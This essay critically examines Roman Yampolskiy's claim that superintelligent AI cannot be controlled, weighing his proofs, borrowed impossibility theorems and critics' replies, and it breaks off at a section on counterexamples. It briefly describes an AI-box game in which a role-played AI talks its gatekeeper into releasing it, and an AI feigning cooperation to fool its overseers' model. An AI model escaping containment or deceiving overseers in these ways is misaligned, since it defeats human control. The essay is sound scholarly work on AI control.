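# Roman Yampolskiy's argument that AI cannot be controlled, and its critics

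## What does Yampolskiy claim, and on what grounds?

The AI control problem is how people could stay in charge of a machine much smarter than they are and still benefit from it. Roman Yampolskiy thinks the problem has no solution. Most researchers who work on it assume that it has one, and disagree about how hard it is to find.

Yampolskiy is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, where he founded a cybersecurity laboratory in 2008. He wrote his doctoral thesis on detecting intruders in computer systems. He was an early researcher in AI safety, and many credit him with coining the term in 2011.

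*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020), a preprint, argues at length that AI cannot be controlled. Yampolskiy presented parts of the argument at a conference and a workshop in 2021, and a journal published the full paper in May 2022 as *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*. His book for general readers, *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024), covers uncontrollability in the sixth of its thirteen chapters, after chapters on why nobody can fully predict, explain or verify what an advanced AI does. The key sentences are almost the same in the preprint and the journal article, and several reappear in the book.

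### What he means by control

Before defining the problem, Yampolskiy collected nearly forty of other people's definitions. The most exact comes from a paper by Worley on alignment, which means making an AI's aims and behaviour fit what people want. Let U_H(x) be the value humanity puts on an outcome x, and U_A(x) the value the AI puts on it. The AI is aligned with humanity over a set of choices if, for every pair x and y in the set, U_H(x) ≤ U_H(y) implies U_A(x) ≤ U_A(y). In other words, whenever humanity likes y at least as much as x, the AI does too. Worley noted that humanity may not have consistent preferences, in which case U_H may not exist.

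Yampolskiy quotes the formula but uses his own definition, a question in ordinary English about how people can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence". This requires both safety and control, which is more than many of the definitions he collected require. A machine that looked after everybody well but took no orders would not satisfy it. His example is babies, who get much more capable adults to serve their interests but are not in charge of the household.

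The "superior form of intelligence" is superintelligence, an AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. Yampolskiy defines it a little more strictly in an interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy* (2024), as a system superior to all humans in all domains. He distinguishes it from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term he prefers to use in its older sense, for a system that can do whatever a human can.

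The two broad ways to try to control such a system are to limit what it can do, by confining it to a restricted environment or fitting an off switch, and to shape its goals, as alignment aims to do. Yampolskiy regards limits on capability as temporary measures at best, and says this is the general view, so control would depend mostly on alignment.

Yampolskiy says openly that he chose the hardest version of the problem, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself, using each improvement to make the next. He starts there for a reason familiar in computer science, which is that whoever solves the hardest case can handle the easier ones too. But a proof that nobody can control such a system would leave open whether people can control one that is only somewhat more capable than they are, or one that cannot change after training. Yampolskiy accepts this. He leaves the average and easy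 cases to future work and mentions a tic-tac-toe program as an AI that people can already control completely.

He thinks the worst case matters anyway, because technology will eventually bring us to it and we will have only one try at it. That may well be right, but an argument about the worst case is narrower than some of his own conclusions, which refer to "less intelligent agents" and "more intelligent agents" in general, without mentioning self-improvement.

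### A limited claim and a strong one

Two different claims run through the preprint, and much of the dispute comes from reading one as the other.

Yampolskiy's limited claim is that nobody can guarantee control of an advanced AI. He writes that safety and control "can't be attained simultaneously with 100% certainty". On this view, the best we can hope for is safer AI.

Yampolskiy's strong claim is that people will fail to design a superintelligence they can control because "no such design is possible, it doesn't exist", not because they will overlook the right design among the many possible ones.

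The strong claim goes much further than the limited one, because it is about which machines could exist at all. The limited claim is about guarantees, and something like it holds for bridges and aeroplanes. A safe design might exist even though nobody could prove it safe, and in places Yampolskiy seems to allow for this. He writes that even if someone could construct a safe system, proving it safe would be impossible. He also writes that safe designs, "even if they existed", would be a tiny minority of the possible ones, so nobody should expect to find one by luck. Both remarks are fallback positions for a reader who has not accepted the strong claim.

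One passage is harder to reconcile with Yampolskiy's strong claim. He describes a compromise in which people give up some of an AI's capability for some control, and he says the resulting system "can still be very beneficial and present only a limited degree of risk". He could reply that such a system is no longer the unrestricted superintelligence he is writing about, since he also holds that a restricted intelligence cannot outperform. That is a fair reply, but it means the strong claim covers less than it appears to.

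Yampolskiy moves from one claim to the other mostly because of the size of the stakes. He says that when the possible loss is human extinction, there is "no such thing as partial safety", and a method that falls short of certainty has failed. A critic can reject this step and still accept everything before it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on the problem of controlling AI, distinguished two uses of "impossible": a mathematical proof from stated axioms, and "I can't see any way to do that". Yudkowsky admitted to using the word only in the second way. Yampolskiy quotes the distinction and says that he is after the first kind. But as Yudkowsky also pointed out, anyone who calls friendly AI theoretically impossible "dares to quantify over every possible mind design", so a single counterexample would refute them. Yudkowsky was still pessimistic. He thought it more likely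 that the problem has a solution which nobody will reach in time, and in 2017 he bet that unaligned AI would destroy the world by 2030. Yampolskiy notes that the bet was intended to improve the world's odds.

Other writers whom Yampolskiy quotes show a similar split between the limited claim and the strong one. Luke Muehlhauser, who also wrote about friendly AI, grants the limited claim that we can never be completely sure our formal reasoning contains no errors, so even a "provably friendly" AI would come without a full guarantee. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, doubts that there is much evidence for the strong claim. He argues that clean algorithmic problems usually either are solved within ten years or turn out to be provably impossible, so an early failure to solve alignment is weak evidence about whether anyone can. Lex Fridman, the podcaster, took both positions in one conversation,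 agreeing that nobody can prove a sufficiently complex program completely safe and saying a little later that he did not understand "why we're screwed".

Yampolskiy complains that people who believe AI can be controlled offer opinions, sometimes with probabilities, instead of proofs or rigorous arguments. One of his examples is Tobias Baumann, who put the chance of successful alignment, in a narrow sense, at about 90%, then at about 80% after allowing for the views of other thoughtful people. Baumann did give reasons, including that designers can set an AI's goals and internal structure as they like, which no employer can do with an employee. Yampolskiy is nearly as critical of the people who agree with him, and finds no proofs or rigour in their writings either. He aims to provide both.

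### The grounds

One sound argument would be enough, Yampolskiy writes, but the question is so important that he gives several, in case some of them fail.

He begins with a proof of his own. It divides control into four types, from literal obedience to letting the AI decide everything, and he argues that none of them gives people both safety and control. Next he borrows impossibility results from other fields, such as control theory and computer science. An impossibility result is a proof that no method can do a stated thing under stated assumptions, and his argument is that controlling a superintelligence would require doing several of these forbidden things. (He told Fridman that a later survey covers about fifty such results, "which may or may not be relevant to this problem".)

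Yampolskiy also argues, more simply, that whoever is more intelligent will end up in control. On this view, anything able to restrain a superintelligence would have to be at least as intelligent, and would then need restraining itself, and so on without end.

Yampolskiy's empirical evidence is his collection of dozens of AI failures. In the Fridman interview, he said that these failures had always been in proportion to what the system could do. For example, a spell checker misspells a word, or a game program loses a game it should have drawn. By this reasoning, a system able to affect all of humanity would fail on that scale. Fridman objected that it is a big leap from software doing something unintended to software killing billions of people, and that he had seen no illustration of significant damage by an intelligent system. Yampolskiy agreed that there had been no terrible accident of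 that size, but thought smaller ones would not help much because people get used to them. He compared them to a vaccine, saying that after an accident that killed twelve people, everyone else would still be here and the research would continue.

The record seems to support the limited claim but gives very little support to the strong one. It covers only systems that people have built, not untried designs, and by Yampolskiy's own account most AI projects put no resources into avoiding unwanted side effects.

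Yampolskiy considers malicious users the hardest problem for anyone defending control. He argues that if bad people cannot control an AI, the rest of us have lost control of it too, and if they can, we may lose much more. This leaves out an AI that takes orders from some people and refuses others. Yampolskiy could answer with what he calls the Fundamental Thesis of Security, that every security system eventually fails, but this supports only the limited claim that control cannot be guaranteed. A few pages later, he also counts it as good news that bad actors will be unable to exploit an uncontrollable AI fully, which is a little odd given this argument.

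Finally he makes a demand. Those who believe that people can control superintelligence should prove it, ideally by showing how, before anyone builds one.

### From the preprint to the headlines

The book's publisher, Taylor & Francis, announced it in early 2024 under the headline *There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled*. This is weaker than either of Yampolskiy's claims, because a person who fully expected control to work could still agree that nobody has shown it to be possible. Further down, the announcement includes the strong claim word for word, and then his assurance that "we can make AI safer in proportion to our efforts". A reader could take almost any of these to be the book's thesis.

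In the preprint, Yampolskiy says that misaligned AI is the only outcome we will get "in the absence of an effective safety program", and under that condition he calls it an "almost guaranteed event" with the potential to cause an existential catastrophe. The announcement prints the phrase "almost guaranteed event" without the condition. In a second quotation there, the same words describe the development of superintelligence itself.

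The Courthouse News article *Uncontrollable artificial technology could lead to catastrophe* opened with a call to stop developing AI and a warning that otherwise "apocalypse awaits". Yampolskiy was more measured in his email to the reporter, saying that catastrophe was not guaranteed, "but very likely". He told Fridman that he favours narrow systems for particular problems such as protein folding, and that he wants to pause only general superintelligence, until developers can show certain safety capabilities. If those are impossible, as he believes, the pause becomes a permanent ban.

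The best-known estimate attributed to Yampolskiy is a 99.9% chance that AI will wipe out humanity. It comes from coverage of the Fridman interview in June 2024, and people often repeat it as 99.9% within a hundred years. Earlier that spring, TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* gave his estimate as 99.999999%, compared with 10% over the next twenty years from Geoffrey Hinton and 20% from Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent researchers in the field.

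Fridman asked Yampolskiy for the probability that superintelligent AI will destroy human civilization. Yampolskiy asked over what period, and Fridman suggested a century. Yampolskiy compared the control of superintelligence to a "perpetual safety machine", as impossible as perpetual motion, and said that the question amounted to asking whether the most complex software ever written would work first time and stay free of bugs "for a hundred years or more". He did not reply with a percentage. Fridman put Yampolskiy's estimate at "99.99 and many more nines" when introducing the episode. Yampolskiy's own figure of "99.9", given over an hour in, described how close mathematical checking of software could come to complete assurance.

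Business Insider put the figure in a headline in early June 2024, *Why this AI researcher thinks there's a 99.9% chance AI wipes us out*. Two years later, VladTV used it in the title of a video interview, *AI Has a 99.9% Chance of Wiping Out Humanity* (2026). The text accompanying the interview gives no period for the estimate and does not quote Yampolskiy saying it. The number is therefore best read as a sign of how sure he is, and there is little support for it as a forecast for a particular century.

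Yampolskiy's argument about control does not by itself show that AI will cause human extinction. In the preprint he writes that losing control "doesn't necessarily mean existential risk", only that we are no longer in charge, and he described to Fridman a future in which people are safe and alive but decide nothing, "like animals in a zoo". To conclude that AI will cause extinction, he needs a further premise, which he gave in his email to Courthouse News. He wrote that, by default, most non-human agents would not share our values, and that an agent that does not share them will change the world in ways we cannot live with.

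## Does his own proof work?

Yampolskiy's own proof, based on four types of control, takes up about two pages of the preprint. It succeeds only if the four types cover every way of controlling an AI and his argument against each is sound.

### Four ways to stop a car

Yampolskiy illustrates the types with a self-driving car whose passenger says "Please stop the car!"

Under explicit control the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway, because it takes orders almost literally. He thinks assistants such as Siri work like this today. Under implicit control the car stops at the first safe opportunity, perhaps on the shoulder. Under aligned control it works out that the passenger probably wants a restroom, and drives on to the next rest stop. Under delegated control the car stops at the gym without waiting for an order, because it believes the passenger would benefit from a workout.

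Yampolskiy also considers a human–machine hybrid, but expects the human brain to become the slower half and eventually drop out. He says the same analysis applies to other people's classifications, such as a six-step scale running from an "operator" that carries out commands to a "commander" that replaces the human. The four types plausibly cover everything if they are points on a scale like this one, but then his proof depends heavily on what he can show about the middle of the scale.

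Yampolskiy gives the general idea before the proof. People are a danger to themselves and to each other, so an AI that obeys all their orders will sometimes do harm. If the AI makes the decisions instead, people are no longer in control.

### "Disobey!"

Yampolskiy uses a paradox to argue against explicit control. Someone orders the AI, "Disobey!" If it obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has also failed to follow an order. He concludes that the AI is uncontrolled either way. He took the idea from the liar paradox ("This sentence is false") and from Kurt Gödel, who used a sentence that refers to itself to show that no consistent, mechanical set of rules can prove every truth of arithmetic.

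The paradox works only if the order refers to itself. If "Disobey!" means "disobey my next order", the AI can comply, and the order is foolish but not paradoxical. If the order does refer to itself, nothing the AI could do would count as obeying it. So it is true that no agent can obey every order a person can put into words, but this is a small result.

A human assistant whose boss says "Disobey!" can't comply either, and would probably ask what the boss meant. The boss can still send the assistant on an errand or tell them to go home. The paradox doesn't depend on how intelligent the machine is, and Yampolskiy's own example of explicit control is Siri. So if the paradox shows that a superintelligence is out of control, it shows the same about Siri, and "control" here can't mean the kind people worry about losing.

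Yampolskiy distinguishes "Disobey!" from merely impossible orders, such as "draw a four-sided triangle". The two differ logically, but it's hard to see why that matters for control, since in both cases the person has not picked out anything for the AI to do. Remmelt Ellen, a research coordinator at the training programme AI Safety Camp, agrees with Yampolskiy that people cannot control AGI well enough to stay safe. Yet Ellen, in *Fundamental Controllability Limits*, defines control of one system over another as the ability to bring it into the states one wants. "Disobey!" describes no such state, so by this definition it is not a test of control.

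Suppose the AI answers that the order makes no sense, then shuts down when told to. Most people would say it is under control. Yampolskiy would probably reply that shut-off mechanisms are only temporary measures and that a superintelligence would find a way around them. That may well be true, but it is a separate argument about minds clever enough to resist us, and the paradox does not strengthen it.

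The paradox also has no bearing on safety, although Yampolskiy introduces it as a proof that *safe* explicit control is impossible. The example of the car that stops in the middle of the highway is better evidence. But he agrees that precise obedience is a naive and "not a desirable type" of control, so this part of the proof rules out a kind of control that hardly anyone wants.

He restated the argument for general readers in *The Uncontrollability of AI*, an article in Daily Philosophy. He again introduces the paradox as a proof, but ends by saying only that such orders "illustrate" the impossibility of "full safe explicit control". He also makes the much broader claim there that "no version of human control over AI is achievable".

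### Replacing humanity

Delegated control involves no human control by definition, so Yampolskiy has to argue that it is also unsafe. He argues against Yudkowsky's proposal of coherent extrapolated volition, in which the AI would do what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster", were more the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together.

Yampolskiy writes H_0 for humanity as it is now and H_10000000 for the version the AI extrapolates from it. H_0 would not accept the values of H_10000000 if they came all at once. An AI acting on those values would therefore conflict with living people, and would have to force the values on them or alter them until they agreed. He counts the alteration as replacement, because there would be no continuity between us and the altered people. He also thinks it likely that the enhanced humanity would adopt a value that is itself dangerous,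 such as antinatalism, the view that it is wrong to bring people into existence. In a scenario he quotes from Metzinger, a benevolent superintelligence reasons that nobody can suffer from not existing, and concludes that non-existence would be best for all future conscious beings on Earth.

This is a serious worry about Yudkowsky's proposal, but Yampolskiy quotes only half of Yudkowsky's sentence in the proof. The omitted half, which he includes earlier in the preprint, requires that our wishes be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". If people today would reject a sudden jump to H_10000000, the proposal seems to forbid one. Yampolskiy could reply that the AI would interpret that condition and nobody could overrule it. This is a good reason not to trust the AI, but it doesn't show that the AI would have to replace us.

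He also argues more generally that a superintelligent adviser would by definition have values "superior but different from ours", because an adviser with the same values would not be very useful. This seems wrong. A doctor and a patient can both want the patient to live, and the doctor is still useful because she knows which drug to give. In terms of Worley's formula, an AI could rank outcomes just as humanity does and still know far better which actions lead to which outcomes. Everitt and Hutter, whom Yampolskiy quotes earlier in the preprint, similarly argue that a more intelligent AI is no threat as long as it strives only to help us achieve our own goals.

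A weaker version of Yampolskiy's argument is more convincing. What people value depends partly on what they believe, and someone who learned vastly more might stop caring about things that matter to them now. An adviser's values could move away from ours this way, and we might be unable to tell whether it had understood something or gone wrong. But Yampolskiy needs to show that this is unavoidable, not just possible.

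His proof also depends on the premise that any difference in values makes us unsafe, which he states without argument. Neighbours with different values mostly do each other no harm, though the same may not be true of humans and a superintelligence.

### The types in between

Yampolskiy gives implicit and aligned control very little space. He calls them "just intermediates" between the two extremes, "based on multivariate optimization", but does not write down anything to optimise. He says each trades some safety for some control and guarantees neither, and concludes that humanity is "either protected or respected, but not both".

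Readers objected to this step when Ellen and Karl von Wendt, a German novelist who also writes about AI risk, summarised the journal article on LessWrong, a forum about AI and rationality. The post, with Yampolskiy as a co-author, appeared on 20 November 2022 and attracted little attention. GreaterWrong (2022), another site for reading the forum, shows it with ten points and two comments.

One commenter agreed that controlling a superintelligence raises severe problems, but completely disagreed that the arguments prove anything about impossibility. The commenter called them "primarily about grossly non-central semantics", meaning that they relied on odd uses of the words and missed what people mean by them. The commenter also complained that the post dealt poorly with two extremes and didn't support its claim that nothing between them could work.

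The complaint about the extremes seems right, because control can fail at both extremes without failing everywhere between them. In Yampolskiy's own example of implicit control, the passenger asked the car to stop, the car stopped on the shoulder, and nobody was hurt. The paradox doesn't carry over to the middle types either, since an AI with some common sense can ask what "Disobey!" is supposed to mean. Yampolskiy can still correctly say that the car might misjudge the shoulder, so neither safety nor control is guaranteed, but this supports only his limited claim.

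The other comment passed on feedback from Linda Linsefors, who started AI Safety Camp. She thought the summary highlighted some of the weakest parts of the paper and undersold the most important ones, such as its survey of impossibility theorems from other fields. She expected the summary to make people less interested in Yampolskiy's work, and was not surprised that one comment had received more upvotes than the post.

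The summary is only partly to blame. Von Wendt and Ellen kept the original wording where they could, and their summary gives the paradox almost word for word. But they left out the proof's main qualification, a sentence in the preprint that limits it to "100% certainty", and they began by saying that the paper "shows" that people cannot control a self-improving AGI. Neither comment is a reply from Yampolskiy, and he does not seem to have answered these criticisms anywhere else.

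### What the proof does show

That missing sentence is the best defence of the proof, because with it the proof has to support only the limited claim. Yampolskiy described his research in similar terms in the Future of Life Institute interview *Roman Yampolskiy on the Uncontrollability, Incomprehensibility, and Unexplainability of AI*, where he asked, "Can we actually create 100% safe systems?" A guarantee of obedience has to cover every order, so the single order "Disobey!" is a fair counterexample. For the middle types, he needs to show only that they could fail.

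He could reach the same conclusion without the paradox. Suppose someone orders an AI to do something harmful. If it obeys, it is not safe, and if it refuses, that person is not fully in control. So as long as people can give harmful orders, no AI can be both perfectly safe and perfectly obedient. Yampolskiy starts from more or less this argument, and it is valid.

Yampolskiy's proof is also valid for lawnmowers. A mower that always goes where its owner steers can run over a foot. If it stops before hitting the foot, it does not follow the owner's steering, but most owners would be glad it stopped and would not feel that they had lost control. The conflict arises because complete control means that the machine carries out every order, including harmful ones, so it does not depend on how intelligent the machine is. Read this way, the proof succeeds, but we learn almost nothing from it about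 superintelligence.

A proof of the strong claim would have to be quite different. In a passage Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky described two forms it could take. One would show that an AI cannot modify itself many times while keeping its goals knowably stable and its total chance of failure low. Yampolskiy chose a self-improving superintelligence as his case, but he doesn't use self-improvement in his arguments about the four types.

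### Uncontrollable by definition

In a philosophy paper from the year before the preprint, *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem*, Rudnick (2019) argues for an even stronger conclusion than Yampolskiy's, that there is no possible world in which humans control a superintelligence. In summary, the ten-step argument is that a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than every human, and that controlling it means limiting what it can do, which requires being at least as intelligent as it is. A human who controlled one would therefore be at least as intelligent as something more intelligent than all humans, which is a contradiction.

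The proof depends almost entirely on the premise that only an equal or greater intelligence can limit a superintelligence. Rudnick raises an apparent counterexample, a parasitic fungus that controls a more intelligent ant by taking over its muscles and making it bite down on a leaf. Rudnick answers that the premise covers only superintelligences and that limits may stop working on minds above some threshold, but admits that the reason superintelligences should be special is unknown.

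Rudnick supports the premise by comparing control to a chess game against the program AlphaZero. Nobody can beat it fairly without matching its intelligence at chess, and controlling a superintelligence would be a similar contest over the whole world. But the designers of an AI may be able to choose what it wants, which chess players cannot do with their opponents.

Rudnick takes this objection seriously. People might give an AI a goal before it became more intelligent than they were, and it might keep that goal as it improved, because changing the goal would look bad by the standards of the one it already had. In a well-known illustration, Gandhi would refuse to press a button that made him want to kill. Alternatively, a superintelligence might consent to limits. Either possibility would make the premise false.

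Rudnick replies by requiring "significant" control, meaning limits that would not exist without human intervention and that last as long as the AI does. A goal could fail this test if the AI keeps it only because it wants to. A cosmic ray might flip a bit in the AI's mind, just as brain damage might change Gandhi's judgement.

This argument is open to the same objection as Yampolskiy's proof, because its conclusion also depends on a very demanding definition of control. We cannot know in advance that the AI's goal will last, but it doesn't follow that it won't. If it did, less intelligent people would have placed a lasting limit on a superintelligence. The cosmic ray example also conflicts with Rudnick's view, which allows that a still greater intelligence could control a superintelligence, because that intelligence could not rule out every accident either. If control requires ruling out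 all accidents, nobody controls anything, however intelligent they are.

Rudnick's argument is still better than the paradox in one way: it depends on the AI being more intelligent than us, so it does not apply to Siri. Its premise about intelligence, if true, would be a reason to think that people cannot control a superintelligence. But the premise is a conjecture about what very intelligent minds can escape from, and it needs evidence. The little evidence Rudnick mentions comes from two games in which Yudkowsky played an AI locked in a box, communicating only by text with a gatekeeper who would receive $10 for keeping him in. Both times the gatekeeper let him out. Two games are enough to show that a guard who can be persuaded is a poor safeguard, but not that every other limit would fail.

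## Do the borrowed theorems rule out a safe AI?

Yampolskiy's own proof shows very little about superintelligence in particular, so his case depends more on the theorems he borrows from other fields. He argues that controlling an AI would require tasks that these theorems rule out, such as predicting what it will do and verifying that its program is safe.

This argument is valid in form, since nobody can finish a job that includes an impossible step. But it applies only if control requires the same task that the theorem proves impossible. Impossibility theorems usually rule out doing something in every case or doing it perfectly, while controlling an AI might only require doing it for one machine, or doing it well enough.

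*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), the survey that Yampolskiy later described to Fridman, lists the theorems. Brcic and Yampolskiy report that some of them are too specific or rely on implicit assumptions that limit their use. Rice's theorem and the Good Regulator Theorem, both on the list, show how much depends on a theorem's exact wording.

### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. "Never does anything unsafe" is such a property, provided somebody can define "unsafe" precisely.

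The proof relies on the halting problem. Some programs eventually stop and others run forever, and Alan Turing had shown in the 1930s that no procedure can tell which is which for every program. Now suppose somebody had a perfect safety checker. Take any program P, and write a new program with two steps:

1. Run P, sealed off so that it cannot affect anything else.
2. Do something unsafe.

The new program reaches its second step only if P halts, so it is unsafe exactly when P halts. By checking the new program, the perfect checker could therefore decide whether P halts. No procedure can do this for every P, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

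*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) also describes a version in which the AI contains a copy of the checker, runs it on its own code, and does the opposite of whatever the checker predicts. This version looks more like an AI outwitting its overseers. It resembles the "Disobey!" paradox but is rigorous.

Real computers have limited memory, so strictly speaking the theorem does not apply to them. Somebody could in principle check every state the machine can be in. But a machine with M bits of memory has 2^M states, and Melo and colleagues point out that the computer doing the checking would have to be much larger than the one it checks. Somebody would then have to check the larger computer.

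### Arbitrary programs and particular ones

In January 2021, *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*, a paper by Alfonseca and colleagues, used this reasoning to argue that nobody can ensure a superintelligence is safe. Brcic and Yampolskiy include it in their list. The paper received a lot of press attention, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, whose researchers take AI risk seriously, replied the next month.

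CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) accepts the theorem but rejects the conclusion. Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that works on arbitrary programs, but engineers are interested in particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but we can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. If Rice's theorem ruled out safe AI, it would also rule out every other kind of reliable software.

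Although the reply does not mention Yampolskiy, it applies to his use of the theorem, because he also needs to infer "nobody can check this program" from "no checker works on every program".

Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated the objection. They assumed that a superintelligence could run any program as part of its thinking, so a guarantee about the AI would require a guarantee about arbitrary programs. CSER answered that designers could build the AI not to do this. An AI could be better than people at everything they do without running arbitrary programs. A person with pencil, paper and enough time could also carry out any program, and we do not consider people unpredictable in principle.

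I think there is a further answer, which is that running unknown code is not the same as letting it do anything it likes.

A web browser runs whatever code a page sends it, without first determining whether that code will ever stop. Its designers concentrate on limiting what the code can access. Attackers sometimes get around those limits, which supports Yampolskiy's limited claim but not his strong one.

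People still make the inference that CSER criticised. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, published in April 2026, uses results by Gödel and Turing to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave in undecidable and unpredictable ways. But a system that could run an undecidable computation need never do so, as the person with pencil and paper shows.

In its reply, CSER calls the unintended consequences of complex programs "a great potential source of risk", and denies only that Rice's theorem makes prediction impossible.

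There is now much more evidence that people can verify particular programs. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification, and until recently it took experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's AI model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 places where testers feed data into the libraries. They hold for inputs under 64 MB, on a mathematical model of the processor and operating system.

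Rice's theorem did not prevent any of this. But the libraries are ordinary software, and "does not crash" is a fairly easy property to specify. Claude did not verify the values of a neural network, and nobody has a specification for those.

### Programs that nobody wrote

A defender of Yampolskiy would answer CSER roughly by saying that the distinction between arbitrary and particular programs works well when somebody writes a program to meet a clear specification. The developers of a modern AI instead choose a design, some data and a training method, and training produces the billions of numbers that determine how the system behaves. The system may go on learning afterwards, in a world that its developers cannot fully describe. Brcic and Yampolskiy similarly say that we live in a physical world "for which we do not even know the axioms".

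This is a strong answer, and it explains why the success with software libraries may not carry over to AI. However, it no longer depends much on Rice's theorem. A trained network is still one particular program, even if nobody understands it, and our inability to specify good behaviour is a gap in what we know. That gap might be permanent, but the theorem does not show that it is.

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, a paper first posted in March 2026, tries to prove an impossibility result that applies to trained networks more directly. Agarwal considers a verifier that examines an AI and declares it aligned or not, and asks for three properties. No verifier can have all three, but verifiers can have any two:

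| Property | What it requires | What people can still do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness | The verifier never certifies a misaligned system | Test a sample of inputs and estimate the chance of error |
| Completeness | The verifier certifies every aligned system, for all inputs | Prove good behaviour quickly over a limited range of inputs |
| Tractability | The running time grows only polynomially with the system's size | Prove exact results about moderate-sized networks with limited inputs |

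Part of Agarwal's argument is that checking even simple properties of standard neural networks is NP-hard, so no fast method works on all of them unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Agarwal also uses Rice's theorem for systems that can carry out any computation, but notes that today's language models are not strictly such systems because they have a fixed limit on their input and finite numerical precision. The NP-hardness result is therefore the relevant one for these models.

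The rest of the argument is about how much a verifier can learn from tests. Agarwal imagines a classifier that takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is greater than a threshold θ. It counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. An aligned classifier with θ = 0.04 and a misaligned one with θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between 0.04 and 0.06. A verifier that tries no inputs in that range cannot tell them apart, so if it is sound, meaning it never accepts a misaligned classifier, it must reject both. With n tests and the cutoff for alignment in the worst place, it must wrongly reject every aligned classifier in a range of θ at least 1/(2(n + 1)) wide.

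This proof seems to show less than Agarwal claims, because it assumes that the verifier learns about a system only by trying inputs. Anyone who can open the classifier and read "θ = 0.04" needs no tests. Nobody can yet tell whether a large network is aligned by reading its internal numbers, but the theorem does not show that this is impossible. The NP-hardness result is about the worst case over all networks, so CSER's objection that developers might choose networks that are easier to verify applies again.

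Agarwal also tried a sound and fast method on a very small network, with 32 units in its hidden layer, to prove that the output stayed at or above 0.5 throughout a square region of inputs. The method succeeded for sub-regions covering up to 49% of the square and was inconclusive for those covering 64% or more. The network had reached only 95% accuracy in training, so its output may really have fallen below 0.5 in places. The experiment does not show whether this or the weakness of the method explains the inconclusive results.

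Completeness is probably the easiest of the three properties to give up. Developers need one useful system that passes a sound test, and it matters much less if the test also rejects many safe systems. Agarwal's result does not rule out a useful system that passes. Whether statistical testing could be enough without proof is a separate question about how much safety people should demand.

### How much does a regulator need to know?

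The Good Regulator Theorem comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. Conant and Ashby published it in 1970 in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. To Yampolskiy, the theorem suggests that people cannot control a superintelligence, because they would need a model of it and cannot model a mind so much more capable than their own.

The theorem is weaker than its title. A regulator is anything that responds to a system's state in order to keep some outcome steady, and the theorem is about the simplest of the optimal regulators. It shows that such a regulator must have one definite response to each state of the system. This mapping from states to responses is the "model", and it can leave out almost everything about the system because many different states can share the same response.

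A thermostat has two states, on and off, while the air in a room has an enormous number. A thermostat that always turns the heating on below 20 degrees and off above 20 is a model of the room in this sense, although it holds no information about any particular molecule. The theorem also covers only optimal control, as Brcic and Yampolskiy say, so a regulator that is merely good enough need not meet even this condition.

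Yampolskiy's other premise is that people cannot model a superintelligence. He supports it by arguing that they cannot precisely and consistently predict its actions, even if they know its goals. The survey points out that this does not rule out imperfect predictions that are accurate enough, and raises the question of how much predictability would be sufficient. Someone playing chess against AlphaZero cannot predict its moves, but can predict quite confidently who will win.

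Yampolskiy could fairly reply that a superintelligence, unlike a room controlled by a thermostat, might look for states that its overseers' model treats as the same, such as cooperating and pretending to cooperate. A rough model would then fail where people most needed it. This is a good reason to worry about rough models, but it depends on the AI having a motive to deceive us, and the theorem does not show that it would have one.

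Ashby's law of requisite variety, also in the survey, may support Yampolskiy's argument better. Roughly, a regulator can cancel out a range of disturbances only if it has a wide enough range of responses. This would be a severe problem if people had to counter each possible action of a superintelligence separately, but it matters less if designers can stop most of the harmful actions from arising.

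One critic made a broader complaint in an online exchange with Ellen, who had mentioned a plan to put part of a related argument into mathematical notation. The critic expected the result to resemble Rice's theorem or the Good Regulator Theorem, and to be only slightly relevant to AI because its premises would be too strong. The critic thought the same of the average item on Yampolskiy's list. A theorem with very strong premises can be correct and still apply to hardly any real machine. The critic did not go through the list, but both theorems discussed here fit this description fairly well.

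### Ellen and Landry's extension

Ellen thinks these theorems at least show that control has limits. Ellen also goes further than Yampolskiy, drawing on the work of Forrest Landry, a systems theorist and philosopher, to argue that AGI would eventually cause human extinction whatever goals people gave it.

The argument starts with machines that can maintain and replace all their own parts, from the mines to the chip factories, without human help. Some parts will happen to affect their surroundings in ways that lead to more parts of the same kind, and these will become more common even if no machine intends it. Machines need different conditions from people, such as the extreme heat and toxic chemicals involved in chip production. Ellen argues that the machines would gradually change the environment to suit themselves until people could no longer live in it, and that no built-in control system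 could detect and correct enough of these effects to prevent this. Landry estimates that this would take less than 500 years.

The same critic asked why failures should build up in this way. Highly automated semiconductor factories do not accumulate failures until everyone inside dies, the critic argued, because people and machines notice and correct errors. Ellen replied that factories stay fairly safe for people because they depend on people. If a factory harmed too many workers, the rest would leave, but machines that could do without workers would not face this pressure.

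That is a good answer about factories, but Ellen needs to show that no system of correction could keep up, including one run by a superintelligence that wanted to keep people safe. Evolution works on variations that get copied, and designers can make copying errors in digital systems extremely rare. Ellen describes a way things could go badly wrong over centuries, but gives much less support for the claim that they must. Ellen no longer calls the argument a "proof" and now calls it "formal reasoning".

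### Could a safe design exist?

Critics have suggested several counterexamples to Yampolskiy's strong claim, and he cannot afford even one.
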